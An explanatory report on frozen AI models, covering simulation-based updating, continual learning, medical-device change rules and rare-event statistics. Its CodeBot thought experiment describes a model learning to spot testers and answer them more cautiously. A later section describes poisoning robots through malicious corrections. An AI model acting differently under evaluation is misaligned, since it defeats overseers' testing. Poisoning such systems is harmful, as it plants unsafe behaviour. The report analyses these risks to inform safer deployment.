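# Frozen AI models: updating them safely when feedback comes only from simulation

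## What a frozen model is and how it gets updated

A frozen model is an AI model that stops learning when people start using it. Its parameters stay the same no matter how many questions it answers or miles it drives, until the developer replaces it with a new version. Today's chat assistants work this way, and so does much of the AI in medical devices.

When real use reveals plenty of mistakes, the developer uses them to build the new version. When mistakes are rare or nobody sees them, the developer has to rely on a simulator, a program that imitates the world and computes the consequences of the system's actions. Few systems learn from simulation alone, but many depend on it for the situations in which an error would be worst.

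A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed after deployment, when the system is put into real use. Most modern AI models are neural networks, layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of a connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights in response to examples. One form of training, reinforcement learning, lets the model act and then rewards or penalises the result, so that rewarded actions become more likely. The result of training is a policy, the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes. For example, a robotaxi's policy turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and a chat assistant's policy turns the conversation so far into the next piece of text.

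Medical regulators call a frozen model "locked". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary defines a locked model as one that always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. Chat assistants meet this definition only in part, because they usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. The part of the definition that matters for updating is that use does not change the weights.

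### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sets out the life of a version in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The order matters. Because the freeze comes before the evaluation, testers examine a fixed object, and that same object then ships. Their findings go on describing the model until the next version replaces it. (Whether the findings still describe how the model performs is another matter, since the world around it has not been frozen.)

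The essay's example is an invented coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developer trains it on code up to some date, freezes it, tests it and releases it. Over months of use, a programmer can correct the same mistake a hundred times and see it again the next morning. Eventually the developer collects feedback, then trains, tests and releases a second version. Under continual learning, CodeBot's weights would shift whenever a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, so by month six the model would differ from the one the developer tested. Researchers disagree about whether learning from users immediately would justify using a model that has changed since it was tested.

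The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* divides adaptation into learning, when the algorithm computes how to change its behaviour, and updating, when the changed version goes into use. A frozen system separates these steps, often by months, which gives the developer time to run checks before updating.

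Some arrangements fall between a frozen model and one that keeps learning during use. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a 2021 textbook from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a medical model that is adjusted further after it arrives at a hospital, offline and on local data. Somebody reviews the result, and the model is locked again before clinical use. The term "continual fine-tuning", which Bengio and colleagues list among the ways to keep a released model current, can also mislead. It means training each new version from the previous one, so the weights can still stay fixed during use.

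### Behaviour can change while the weights stay put

A frozen model's behavior can change even though its weights don't, because its input can change. A language model's context is all the input it has when it answers, including the conversation, the developer's instructions and any files. Retrieval looks up documents and adds the relevant parts to the context, and memory adds notes saved from earlier sessions. Clinicians can also adjust even a simple medical classifier without changing its weights, using a setting that accepts more false alarms in return for fewer missed cases.

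Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much an external memory can improve a frozen model's performance. They had Claude Sonnet 5 attempt 97 banking tasks, four times each, with a second language model playing the customer. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a short when-then rule into the memory, which later attempts could search. The memory raised the success rate from 0.248 to 0.397. Mistral Large improved to 1.6 times its baseline when told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

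When the experimenters swapped the models' stores, each model did better with the other's notes than with none, which shows that the lessons were stored outside the weights. The size of the gains deserves more caution because the work comes from a company with its own memory product and the benchmark supplied error-free feedback. The tasks were also repeated, so a stored correction was often close to a stored answer.

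Context-based memory also loses information over time. Systems commonly manage it by compaction, which means summarising old material to make room for new. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of compaction, compared with 80.4% when the same kind of material was trained into the weights. It also describes context-based memory over frozen weights as by far the most common design in production assistants.

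Someone can delete a retrieved document that causes harm, but nobody has a reliable method for removing a harmful pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. However, evaluators never tested what enters a system's memory after the evaluation, so freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that the system will keep behaving as it did in testing.

### Once round the update loop

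Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published an outline of its own loop. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator in which the company trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the driving and picks out what needs improvement. Stripped of the particulars, the loop for a frozen system goes like this, with a way for each step to fail:

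1. A version is in use. The world can drift away from the conditions it was built for.
2. The developer observes something about how it performs, or does not. A failure that nobody notices leaves nothing to work on, and neither does an event that has not happened yet.
3. The developer builds a simulator, or adjusts an existing one, to cover the situations of concern. Wrong assumptions about physics or about how people behave go in at this point.
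4. The developer trains a candidate version. It may learn tricks that work only in the simulator, or get something wrong that the old version handled correctly, which engineers call a regression.
5. The developer tests the candidate. A test in the simulator that supplied the training will tend to miss whatever that simulator has wrong.
6. The developer releases the candidate, and the loop starts again. A fault now reaches every vehicle or user that receives the update, perhaps within hours.

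Steps 3 and 5 need a closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles respond when the Driver brakes or swerves. Waymo (2026) compares testing on replayed data to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Waymo says it hopes to find and test some of the rarest events in closed-loop simulation before its cars meet them on the road. For step 6, Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it installs a safety-relevant software update. Both sources are the company's accounts of its own practice, so they show what the loop looks like but not how well it works.

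### Where real systems fall

These systems differ in whether their weights change during use, and in whether the developer gets field feedback (information from real use that shows whether the system acted well) or only feedback from simulation. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a conference paper that argues for more continual learning, gives examples of three of the four combinations.

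| | Feedback from the field | Feedback only from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change in use | Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, from 2021 | No clear example among deployed systems |
| Weights do not change in use | Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit | TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s |

Lyft's system revises its estimates as the outcomes of real matches come in. Cursor Tab belongs in the row below only on a strict reading. Each version is frozen, but the developer uses user reactions to make a new one every one and a half to two hours, so over a working day it resembles Lyft's system. Chat assistants that go months between versions fit that cell better.

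TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself and then competed with its weights fixed. It is a clear example of a frozen model but a rather favorable case for simulation, because the rules of backgammon are complete and known, which leaves little room for error in simulating the game. Behdin and colleagues make a similar observation about the famous successes of frozen policies, from Go to the control of fusion experiments. In these cases the environment stayed the same, or was easy to simulate accurately, or the deployment was too short or too confined for much to change, whereas none of these conditions holds on a city street.

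The empty cell is not very surprising, because developers who let weights change during use normally do so to learn from that use. A robot could train in an onboard simulator every night and update its weights without ever receiving feedback on the previous day's work, but there is no obvious reason to sell such a robot.

Most real systems fall between the cells. Language model developers combine user feedback with synthetic data, some of it from simulations, and a robotaxi company has both road recordings and simulated driving. A single system can also belong in different columns for different events. A robotaxi fleet constantly gets field feedback on lane changes, but it may never get any on a bridge collapsing ahead of the car. For that event it is a simulation-only system, no matter how many miles it has driven.

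### Shift, gap and rare events

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The FDA calls such changes in a model's inputs "data drift" and lists new patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods as causes. A frozen model cannot adjust its weights in response to these changes.

The reality gap, also called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in the real world. In robotics, Behdin and colleagues attribute it to quantities that are hard to model precisely, such as friction and mass, rendered images that differ from what a camera records, delays between sensing and acting, and parts that wear. Distribution shift can grow slowly after a model's release, but if the model learned in a simulator, the reality gap causes a shift on the first day.

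A rare event here means a situation so infrequent that a model version may be replaced before encountering it. Even the argument for continual learning does not extend to such events. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to deployments where a trustworthy reward signal continues after release, and they concede that without any reward there is nothing to learn from.

A hypothetical company maintains the alarm for one large dam. The alarm uses a frozen classifier that reads pressure and seepage sensors and warns only of a type of internal erosion that engineers expect about once in forty years. The company has no recordings of a real case, so it trained the classifier on simulated ones. Whoever wrote the simulator assumed that seepage rises steeply in the last hours before a failure. At this dam it would rise slowly over several weeks, so the classifier would miss the erosion.

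Every day the log shows no alarm and no erosion. A perfect classifier and one with a cut cable would both produce this log. The company issues a new version every two years, so each version has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being in use when the event occurs. Nearly all versions are therefore replaced without a recorded failure, whether they work or not.

Some feedback does arrive, but it makes matters worse. The classifier occasionally goes off after heavy rain, and the dam's operators complain, so the engineers make the next version less sensitive. The complaints stop, and the new version still catches every simulated failure, because the simulated seepage rises so steeply that even an insensitive classifier would detect it. The update is an improvement by every measure the company has, but it has made the classifier less able to detect the slow seepage that would actually occur. The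 company could discover this by questioning the simulator, or when slow seepage occurs at the dam. If the owner decommissions the dam before either happens, the company may never find out.

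## What freezing gains and what it costs

A developer who freezes a model gives up whatever the model could have learned from use. In return, people use the same version that testers examined, and they cannot alter its weights by accident or on purpose. How worthwhile this is depends mostly on how much the model would have learned from use.

### The case for freezing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative follows a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, through six months of use. Before release, testers establish that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default.

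If CodeBot's weights then shift with use, these findings can go out of date one by one. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, many with good reason, so if CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will learn that an objection usually means it should have said yes. After thousands of such conversations it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also learn to recognize testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than other users' questions.

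These are thought experiments, and the Initiative offers no measurements of how fast these changes would happen. A frozen model might also have learned to recognize tests during its original training, so that problem isn't unique to continual learning. The erosion of refusals is the most convincing scenario because it requires only ordinary users and an ordinary training objective.

A model that learns from every conversation also learns from its tests, so testing it continually may make it better at passing them without making it any safer. The Initiative lists some alternatives to continual testing, such as limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before somebody has to test it again. Another is to check after each batch of updates that the internal mechanisms behind the model's refusals are intact. The Initiative concedes that none of these is ready, and that current methods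 for studying a model's internals assume that the model isn't changing.

A model that learns in use can also lose what it learned earlier, because neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they acquire new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so a model could lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests in the same way that it loses its skill in a programming language.

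Researchers have measured forgetting in medical AI, though not forgetting of safety training. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained each model to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from one of three American hospitals, then retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from another hospital. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On average, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. One model rose from 0.645 to 0.883 at the new hospital but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at the original one.

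The researchers made no special effort to preserve the old skill, so a careful developer would probably lose less. They retrained the models offline, which is how frozen models are updated, so freezing doesn't prevent forgetting. It does give the developer time to test the retrained model on the old hospital's X-rays and discover the loss before it affects a patient.

Freezing also makes faults easier to reproduce. When a frozen model fails, an engineer can reproduce the failure by feeding the recorded input to the same weights, provided that the log also includes any random choices. A continually learning model may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The developer could save a copy of the weights after every update, which takes little storage for a small model, but the engineer would still have to work out which of perhaps thousands of updates introduced the fault. The Initiative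 raises the corresponding legal problem that, if a continually learning model harms someone, the cause might lie in the original training, in what the model learned during use, or in an interaction between the two.

### Poisoned feedback and fixed targets

An attacker poisons a model by planting misleading examples in the data it learns from. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots and other machines that predict the results of their actions, and describes how feedback from use can poison them. A malicious correction can teach a robot that a blocked action is safe, or that it may drive through a restricted area. The immediate damage may be slight, but the lesson stays in the weights and affects what the robot does later. The survey recommends that developers keep robot logs, human corrections and simulator output separate from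 trusted validation data before using any of them for an update.

Users cannot poison frozen weights directly, but they can poison an agent's stored notes. They may also poison the next version if the developer trains it on their feedback, though someone has weeks or months to review that feedback first. A developer who trains only in simulation avoids poisoned field feedback but has to protect the simulator, since a compromised one can produce any number of poisoned training examples.

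A frozen model gives an attacker an unchanging target. Someone who finds an input that fools the current version can take their time practicing the attack, then use it against every copy until the developer ships a fix. If the model learned in a simulator, the attacker also has a good idea of where to look for weaknesses. Liu and colleagues point out that an adversary can pick surfaces, lighting, loads or human behavior that are harmless in the simulator but dangerous in reality. This requires no access to the model's weights.

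A model that learned in use might correct such a weakness after the first few attacks, or the attacker might teach it to keep the weakness. Whether it is easier to attack than a frozen model probably depends on how much of its feedback an outsider can control.

### The case for learning in use

Behdin and colleagues accept that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. But they object that the world changes after release, so the policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They identify four sources of change after deployment.

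Some of the change comes from the system's own actions. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of video alters what its viewers want to see. Conditions also change for reasons outside the system's control, such as the seasons, a shift in the market, or wear in a robot's joints. People may change what they want from the system, for instance because of a new regulation. Some situations are new because no finite period of training can cover everything that happens. These include very rare and very damaging events, which a policy may treat as impossible because none occurred during its training.

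Their theoretical argument starts from a definition by David Abel and colleagues, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. Checkers doesn't meet this definition, because a program has already solved the game and more learning could not improve its results. Behdin and colleagues argue that most real deployments do meet it, because the world is too complicated for any policy the system could store or compute to be best in every situation, so the system does better by adapting to the part of the world it is currently in.

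A learner's step size controls how far each new experience moves its weights. If the step size shrinks to zero, the learner settles on one policy. If it stays above zero, the learner keeps adjusting its policy to recent experience. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Richard Sutton and colleagues in which continuing to adjust worked better than settling, even though the environment never changed. The learner could not observe everything about its situation, so from its point of view the best behavior kept shifting.

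A sawtooth curve illustrates the cost of freezing. Performance declines after release until it falls below a minimum set by human experts. The developer then retrains the model, performance jumps, and the decline starts again. A continual learner's curve stays near the top. The sawtooth is a drawing and contains no data, but Behdin and colleagues report a test with a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while a continual learner keeps working. The test shows that a frozen model can fail as conditions change, but not how much performance a deployed product would lose between retrainings, which depends on how fast its surroundings change and how often the developer retrains it.

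Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab and Lyft as evidence from real products. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. They report that after training on programmers' reactions, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These figures are good evidence that user reactions can improve a model, but weaker evidence for updating it every couple of hours. Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older version give a misleading estimate of how to adjust the new one. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement comes from the method and would exist even if programmers' habits never changed. They also give no comparison with a Cursor Tab updated weekly.

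Lyft's ride-matching system is a stronger example. Lyft matches riders with drivers hundreds of millions of times a year, and each match moves a driver, which changes the options for later matches. According to Behdin and colleagues, the self-updating system let drivers complete millions more rides a year, earned Lyft over $30 million more in annual revenue, and improved pickup times. Lyft tested the system with switchback experiments, alternating between matching policies in live operation and comparing the results. Its engineers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

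Mistakes in both products do little harm and show up quickly. A programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion with a keystroke, and a bad match wastes a few minutes of someone's time. These conditions are very favorable for continual learning, so the two products provide little evidence about how it would work in a system whose worst mistake could kill people and might not happen for forty years.

### Where the reward signal runs out

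Behdin and colleagues' argument covers what they call measurable deployment, where a system lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal. They advise developers to ask whether the system gets ongoing feedback on how well it acts, whether it gets worse without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If the answer to all three is yes, freezing the model loses performance.

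Their example of a doubtful case is a robot vacuum cleaner. Engineers can use instruments to score everything it does in the factory, but in a home, feedback is sporadic, and a worn sensor may give false readings that corrupt what the robot learns. Researchers have trained models to fill in missing rewards from partial feedback, though Behdin and colleagues admit that the method's mathematical guarantees do not hold in the general setting they consider.

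This leaves the simulation-only case open. The argument for freezing depends on a good test, because matching the deployed model to the tested one doesn't help if the test missed the important failures. The argument for continual learning depends on getting corrections from the field. The company with the dam alarm hasn't tested it on a real case of slow erosion and can't expect frequent corrections.

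Yet even the dam alarm gets some feedback, because people complain about false alarms. If it learned from those complaints every day, it would become insensitive sooner than it does with an update every two years, and no engineer would check whether the complaints were a good guide. CodeBot's refusals weaken in a similar way, because annoyed users respond immediately, while the victims of malware are not in the conversation.

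Good everyday feedback can make continual learning more dangerous if it pulls the system away from behavior that matters only rarely. This gives a developer a reason to freeze the model even when most of its feedback is excellent, unless something else protects the behavior that the feedback doesn't cover.

### Learning on a real robot with a backup controller

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) try to provide that protection for physical machines. Their design pairs a reinforcement learning agent (the student) with a controller that engineers derive from a physics model (the teacher). A trigger switches control between them.

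The engineers first set safety limits on the machine's state, which is a list of measurements such as a robot's height and forward speed relative to their targets. A state *s* is safe if −*c* < *C s* < *c*, where *C* selects and combines the measurements and *c* holds the limits. They then define a smaller region inside the safe one by multiplying the limits by a number η between 0 and 1. The student acts and learns freely in the smaller region. When the state reaches its edge, the trigger hands control to the teacher, which steers the machine back inside and returns control to the student. The strip between the two boundaries allows for delays in computing and in the motors.

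Each time the teacher takes over, it uses the latest sensor reading to update a simple linear model of the machine, then calculates its response from that model. The student stores these rescues and learns from them alongside its own experience. Because close calls are rare, a learner that sampled its experience at random would train mostly on uneventful moments. Real-DRL corrects for this by training the student on more rescues as the robot gets closer to its safety limits. It measures danger as *V*(*s*) = *s*ᵀ*P s*, where the matrix *P* is chosen so that every state with *V* below 1 lies within those limits. The share of rescues in each training batch is ρ₁*V*(*s*) + ρ₂, up to a maximum of one, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants that the engineers set.

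Mao and colleagues tried this on a real four-legged robot indoors. They first trained it in a simulator at a target speed of 0.6 meters per second, then told the real robot to walk at 0.35. Real-DRL kept the real robot safe. A comparison policy could not, although it had also trained in the simulator, with randomized delays and friction to prepare it for the reality gap. To test whether the student had learned anything about safety, the researchers switched off the teacher in the first episode and again in the twentieth. By the twentieth, after 300 seconds of learning, the student could keep the robot safe alone. With the whole system running, the robot also coped with kicks, side pushes and weights of around four pounds dropped on its back.

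The researchers ran a harder test in a simulator, on uneven ground with patches of ice. The student learned from scratch, and they compared the methods after 4,500 episodes. With four rival methods, the robot fell or collided with something. The teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds, while Real-DRL took 45.3 seconds and used about a fifth less energy. Learning therefore improved on the conventional controller, at least in simulation, without giving up its protection.

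The mathematical guarantee holds only while the error in the teacher's physics model stays within a known bound. Mao and colleagues say they cannot always ensure this in conditions such as snow squalls or natural disasters, so they add a mechanism that estimates the error as the machine runs and tries to compensate. The guarantee therefore depends on how well a model matches reality, as it does for a policy trained in a simulator, but the teacher can check its model against sensor readings at the moment of danger.

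The real-world results come from one robot indoors, and much of the evidence is on video. More fundamentally, Real-DRL needs sensors that measure how close the machine is to danger and a controller that can return it to safety. Height and speed provide that measure for a walking robot. The dam's owner has no list of limits that would separate slow erosion from an ordinary wet month, and if the engineers could write one, they would hardly need the classifier. Real-DRL makes it safer for a machine to learn from dangers it can measure, but it doesn't help with failures that its sensors and limits don't cover.

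### Changing a medical model in the United States

In regulated industries, developers don't have full control over how often they update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to a medical device on the US market generally requires another submission to the FDA. This discourages frequent updates. In 2019 the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to get around this problem, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

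FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the plan should contain. In outline, the process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer includes the plan in its application to market the device. The plan describes the modifications it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and install them, and their likely effects.
2. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
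3. After the device is on the market, the manufacturer builds one of the planned modifications, for example by retraining the model on new scans.
4. It tests the modified version by the methods and against the criteria in the plan.
5. If the modification fits the plan and passes, the manufacturer can install it without a new marketing submission.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary written for a law firm, that some changes still need a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. In effect, a PCCP is mostly a faster way to replace one locked model with another.

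*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve went through this process. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its developer retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data were not used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The plan also required the developer to check that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

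This is a sensible procedure if the developer has real cases to test on. The dam company could write a plan in the same form, with targets for simulated failures, and its less sensitive classifier would pass. A PCCP fixes the test in advance, so a developer cannot choose a convenient one later, but it can't make up for a lack of real cases.

Few manufacturers have used the procedure so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had an authorized plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. If those 168 were all among the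 794, only 15 of the other 626 would have had a plan. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the researchers counted different things.

These studies count permission to make changes, not retraining. The best count of retraining is older and comes from Wu and colleagues, who examined FDA documents up to July 2023 and found 416 distinct AI devices. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them but reported retraining on new data for only six, or 1.4% of all the devices. By far the most common update was a new prediction task, such as extending a system that found wrist fractures to ankles and elbows. For another 22 devices, the documents mention a change to the model without explaining it. Even if all of these involved retraining, the total would be under 7%.

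Wu and colleagues suspect that manufacturers earn more from new features than from improving an existing model, and they point to the cost of new data and regulatory work. The earliest PCCP that Dabek and colleagues found dates from the third quarter of 2023, just after Wu's data end, so Wu's 1.4% describes the market before manufacturers made much use of them. No later study in this literature counts retraining again, so we can't assume that the share has stayed the same.

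Locked models are still the norm. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI after it reaches the market, describes devices on sale as generally locked and counts more than 1,500 FDA authorizations by June 2026. It also identifies a gap in the evidence on how these devices perform. Manufacturers report adverse events to the FDA, but a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event. A frozen medical model could therefore lose accuracy for years without the decline appearing in the agency's database.

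### Rules elsewhere

China's medical regulator, the NMPA, is stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the NMPA does not allow learning in use and requires the algorithm to be locked. The regulator normally treats a change of algorithm as major, and major changes require a new submission. If the manufacturer only adds training data, the change is major when performance differs from the registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle it through its own quality system.

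The statistical rule is easy to apply, but it works poorly for rare conditions. If a test includes very few examples of a condition, it will seldom find a significant difference, even if the new version has become much worse on that condition. The manufacturer could then treat a harmful update as minor.

The European Union's AI Act regulates change in high-risk systems across many industries. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned in advance and documented in the original assessment are exempt, much as under a PCCP. The Act's text applies this exemption to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, so European law, unlike the Chinese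 rule, allows for continual learning. Providers of these systems must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

It is still unclear how precisely a provider must describe future changes. A plan to "retrain on new patient data" might cover almost anything, but one that lists every dataset would soon be useless. Providers have some time to find out, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

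Other medical regulators may move towards the American model. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how agencies can adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. An airline can receive a retrained model as a new version, but the paper offers no way to approve a model whose weights change in flight.

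Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the protocol's member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after approval. Retraining an autonomous weapon to recognize different targets seems to be a clear case. A smaller update is harder to classify because the treaty does not define how much change makes a weapon new, and a state may not know how much the weapon's behavior has changed until it tests the new version. If the weapon kept learning in the field, reviewers would have no fixed version to assess.

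## Why rare events give so little feedback

To learn how often a frozen model fails, testers need to either observe failures or see enough use without any to conclude that failures are rare. Few versions stay in use long enough for testers to do either with the rarest failures.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. Treat each mile as an independent trial with the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash. The probability of getting through all *n* miles without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A larger *p* makes a clean record less likely, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of a clean record falls to 5%:

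(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It means that if *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no events would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that *p* lies below 3/*n*.

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that robotaxis do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If it had one, it would have to drive about 474 million miles in total.

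Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. They used a slightly higher rate for human drivers, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers by a modest margin, such as 20%, would take billions of miles.

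Today's fleets are much larger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites company data covering 170 million fully autonomous miles. Even if there had been no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had an 18% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Evidence about more common crashes builds up faster, so Waymo can already publish comparisons for crashes involving pedestrians.

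*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics, which start with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and revise it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no useful opinion, the probability that software will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure therefore has a one-in-two chance of running for another *t*₀ hours. By the same formula, a fleet that has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash would have a one-in-four chance of having one within the next 100 million.

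Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a thousand aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years. An observer with no prior opinion of a system's reliability would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure to give it a 50% chance of running for another billion. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

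Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one unit, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

They did find a possible exception, a system that has to respond only occasionally but can process a test case quickly. If it receives one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. The dam alarm might qualify, since a computer could simulate many years of seepage readings in a night. This is the statistical case for simulation, but the trials count only if the simulated cases resemble real ones in kind and frequency. A million runs that share a wrong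 assumption about seepage provide no more evidence about real seepage than one run does.

Real miles may not be independent tests either. A thousand cars driving through the same dry city in the same week cover a lot of distance without meeting any snow. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, adds that an assessor can't be certain the trials are independent, and offers a way to include that doubt in the calculation. If the trials are strongly correlated, 300 million miles may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent miles.

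### The chance that a fault surfaces

Much the same mathematics gives the chance that a fault shows itself before the developer replaces the version that contains it. Suppose failures occur at random, on average λ times a year, and the version stays in use for *T* years. Divide those years into *m* intervals, each too short for more than one failure. Each interval has a probability λ*T*/*m* of containing a failure, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − λ*T*/*m*)ᵐ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λ*T*), and therefore:

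probability that the fault surfaces = 1 − exp(−λ*T*)

Butler and Finelli derive a formula of the same form for software that receives a steady stream of inputs. For a once-in-50-years failure and a version used for five years, λ*T* is 0.1 and the probability of seeing the failure is 9.5%. If the developer releases a new version every year instead, each has a 2% chance of revealing the fault. Frequent releases help a developer fix known faults, but leave less time to discover unknown ones in each version.

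Over ten five-year versions, a developer has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would have to wait 150 years, three times the 50-year average interval. This is the rule of three again, since exp(−λ*T*) falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3.

The rate λ depends on both how often the dangerous situation comes up and how often the model gets it wrong, so the less often a model fails, the longer its fault is likely to go undiscovered. If the model would handle half of the once-in-50-years events correctly, λ halves and the chance of discovering the fault in five years drops to 4.9%.

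Running more copies raises λ. If the company installed the same alarm at a hundred similar dams, it could expect two failures a year and would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one in that time. Large robotaxi fleets likewise get feedback sooner on local hazards, such as the flooded roads that led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles. But more copies help only when they encounter a hazard separately. If a solar storm disrupts satellite navigation everywhere, a thousand cars will encounter it no sooner than one car would, and they may all fail at the same time.

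Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems at IBM in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Customers of such a system may still see failures regularly, because it has many faults and runs on many machines. But each of these faults is almost undetectable, and repairing one hardly changes the total number of failures.

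### What an update does to the evidence

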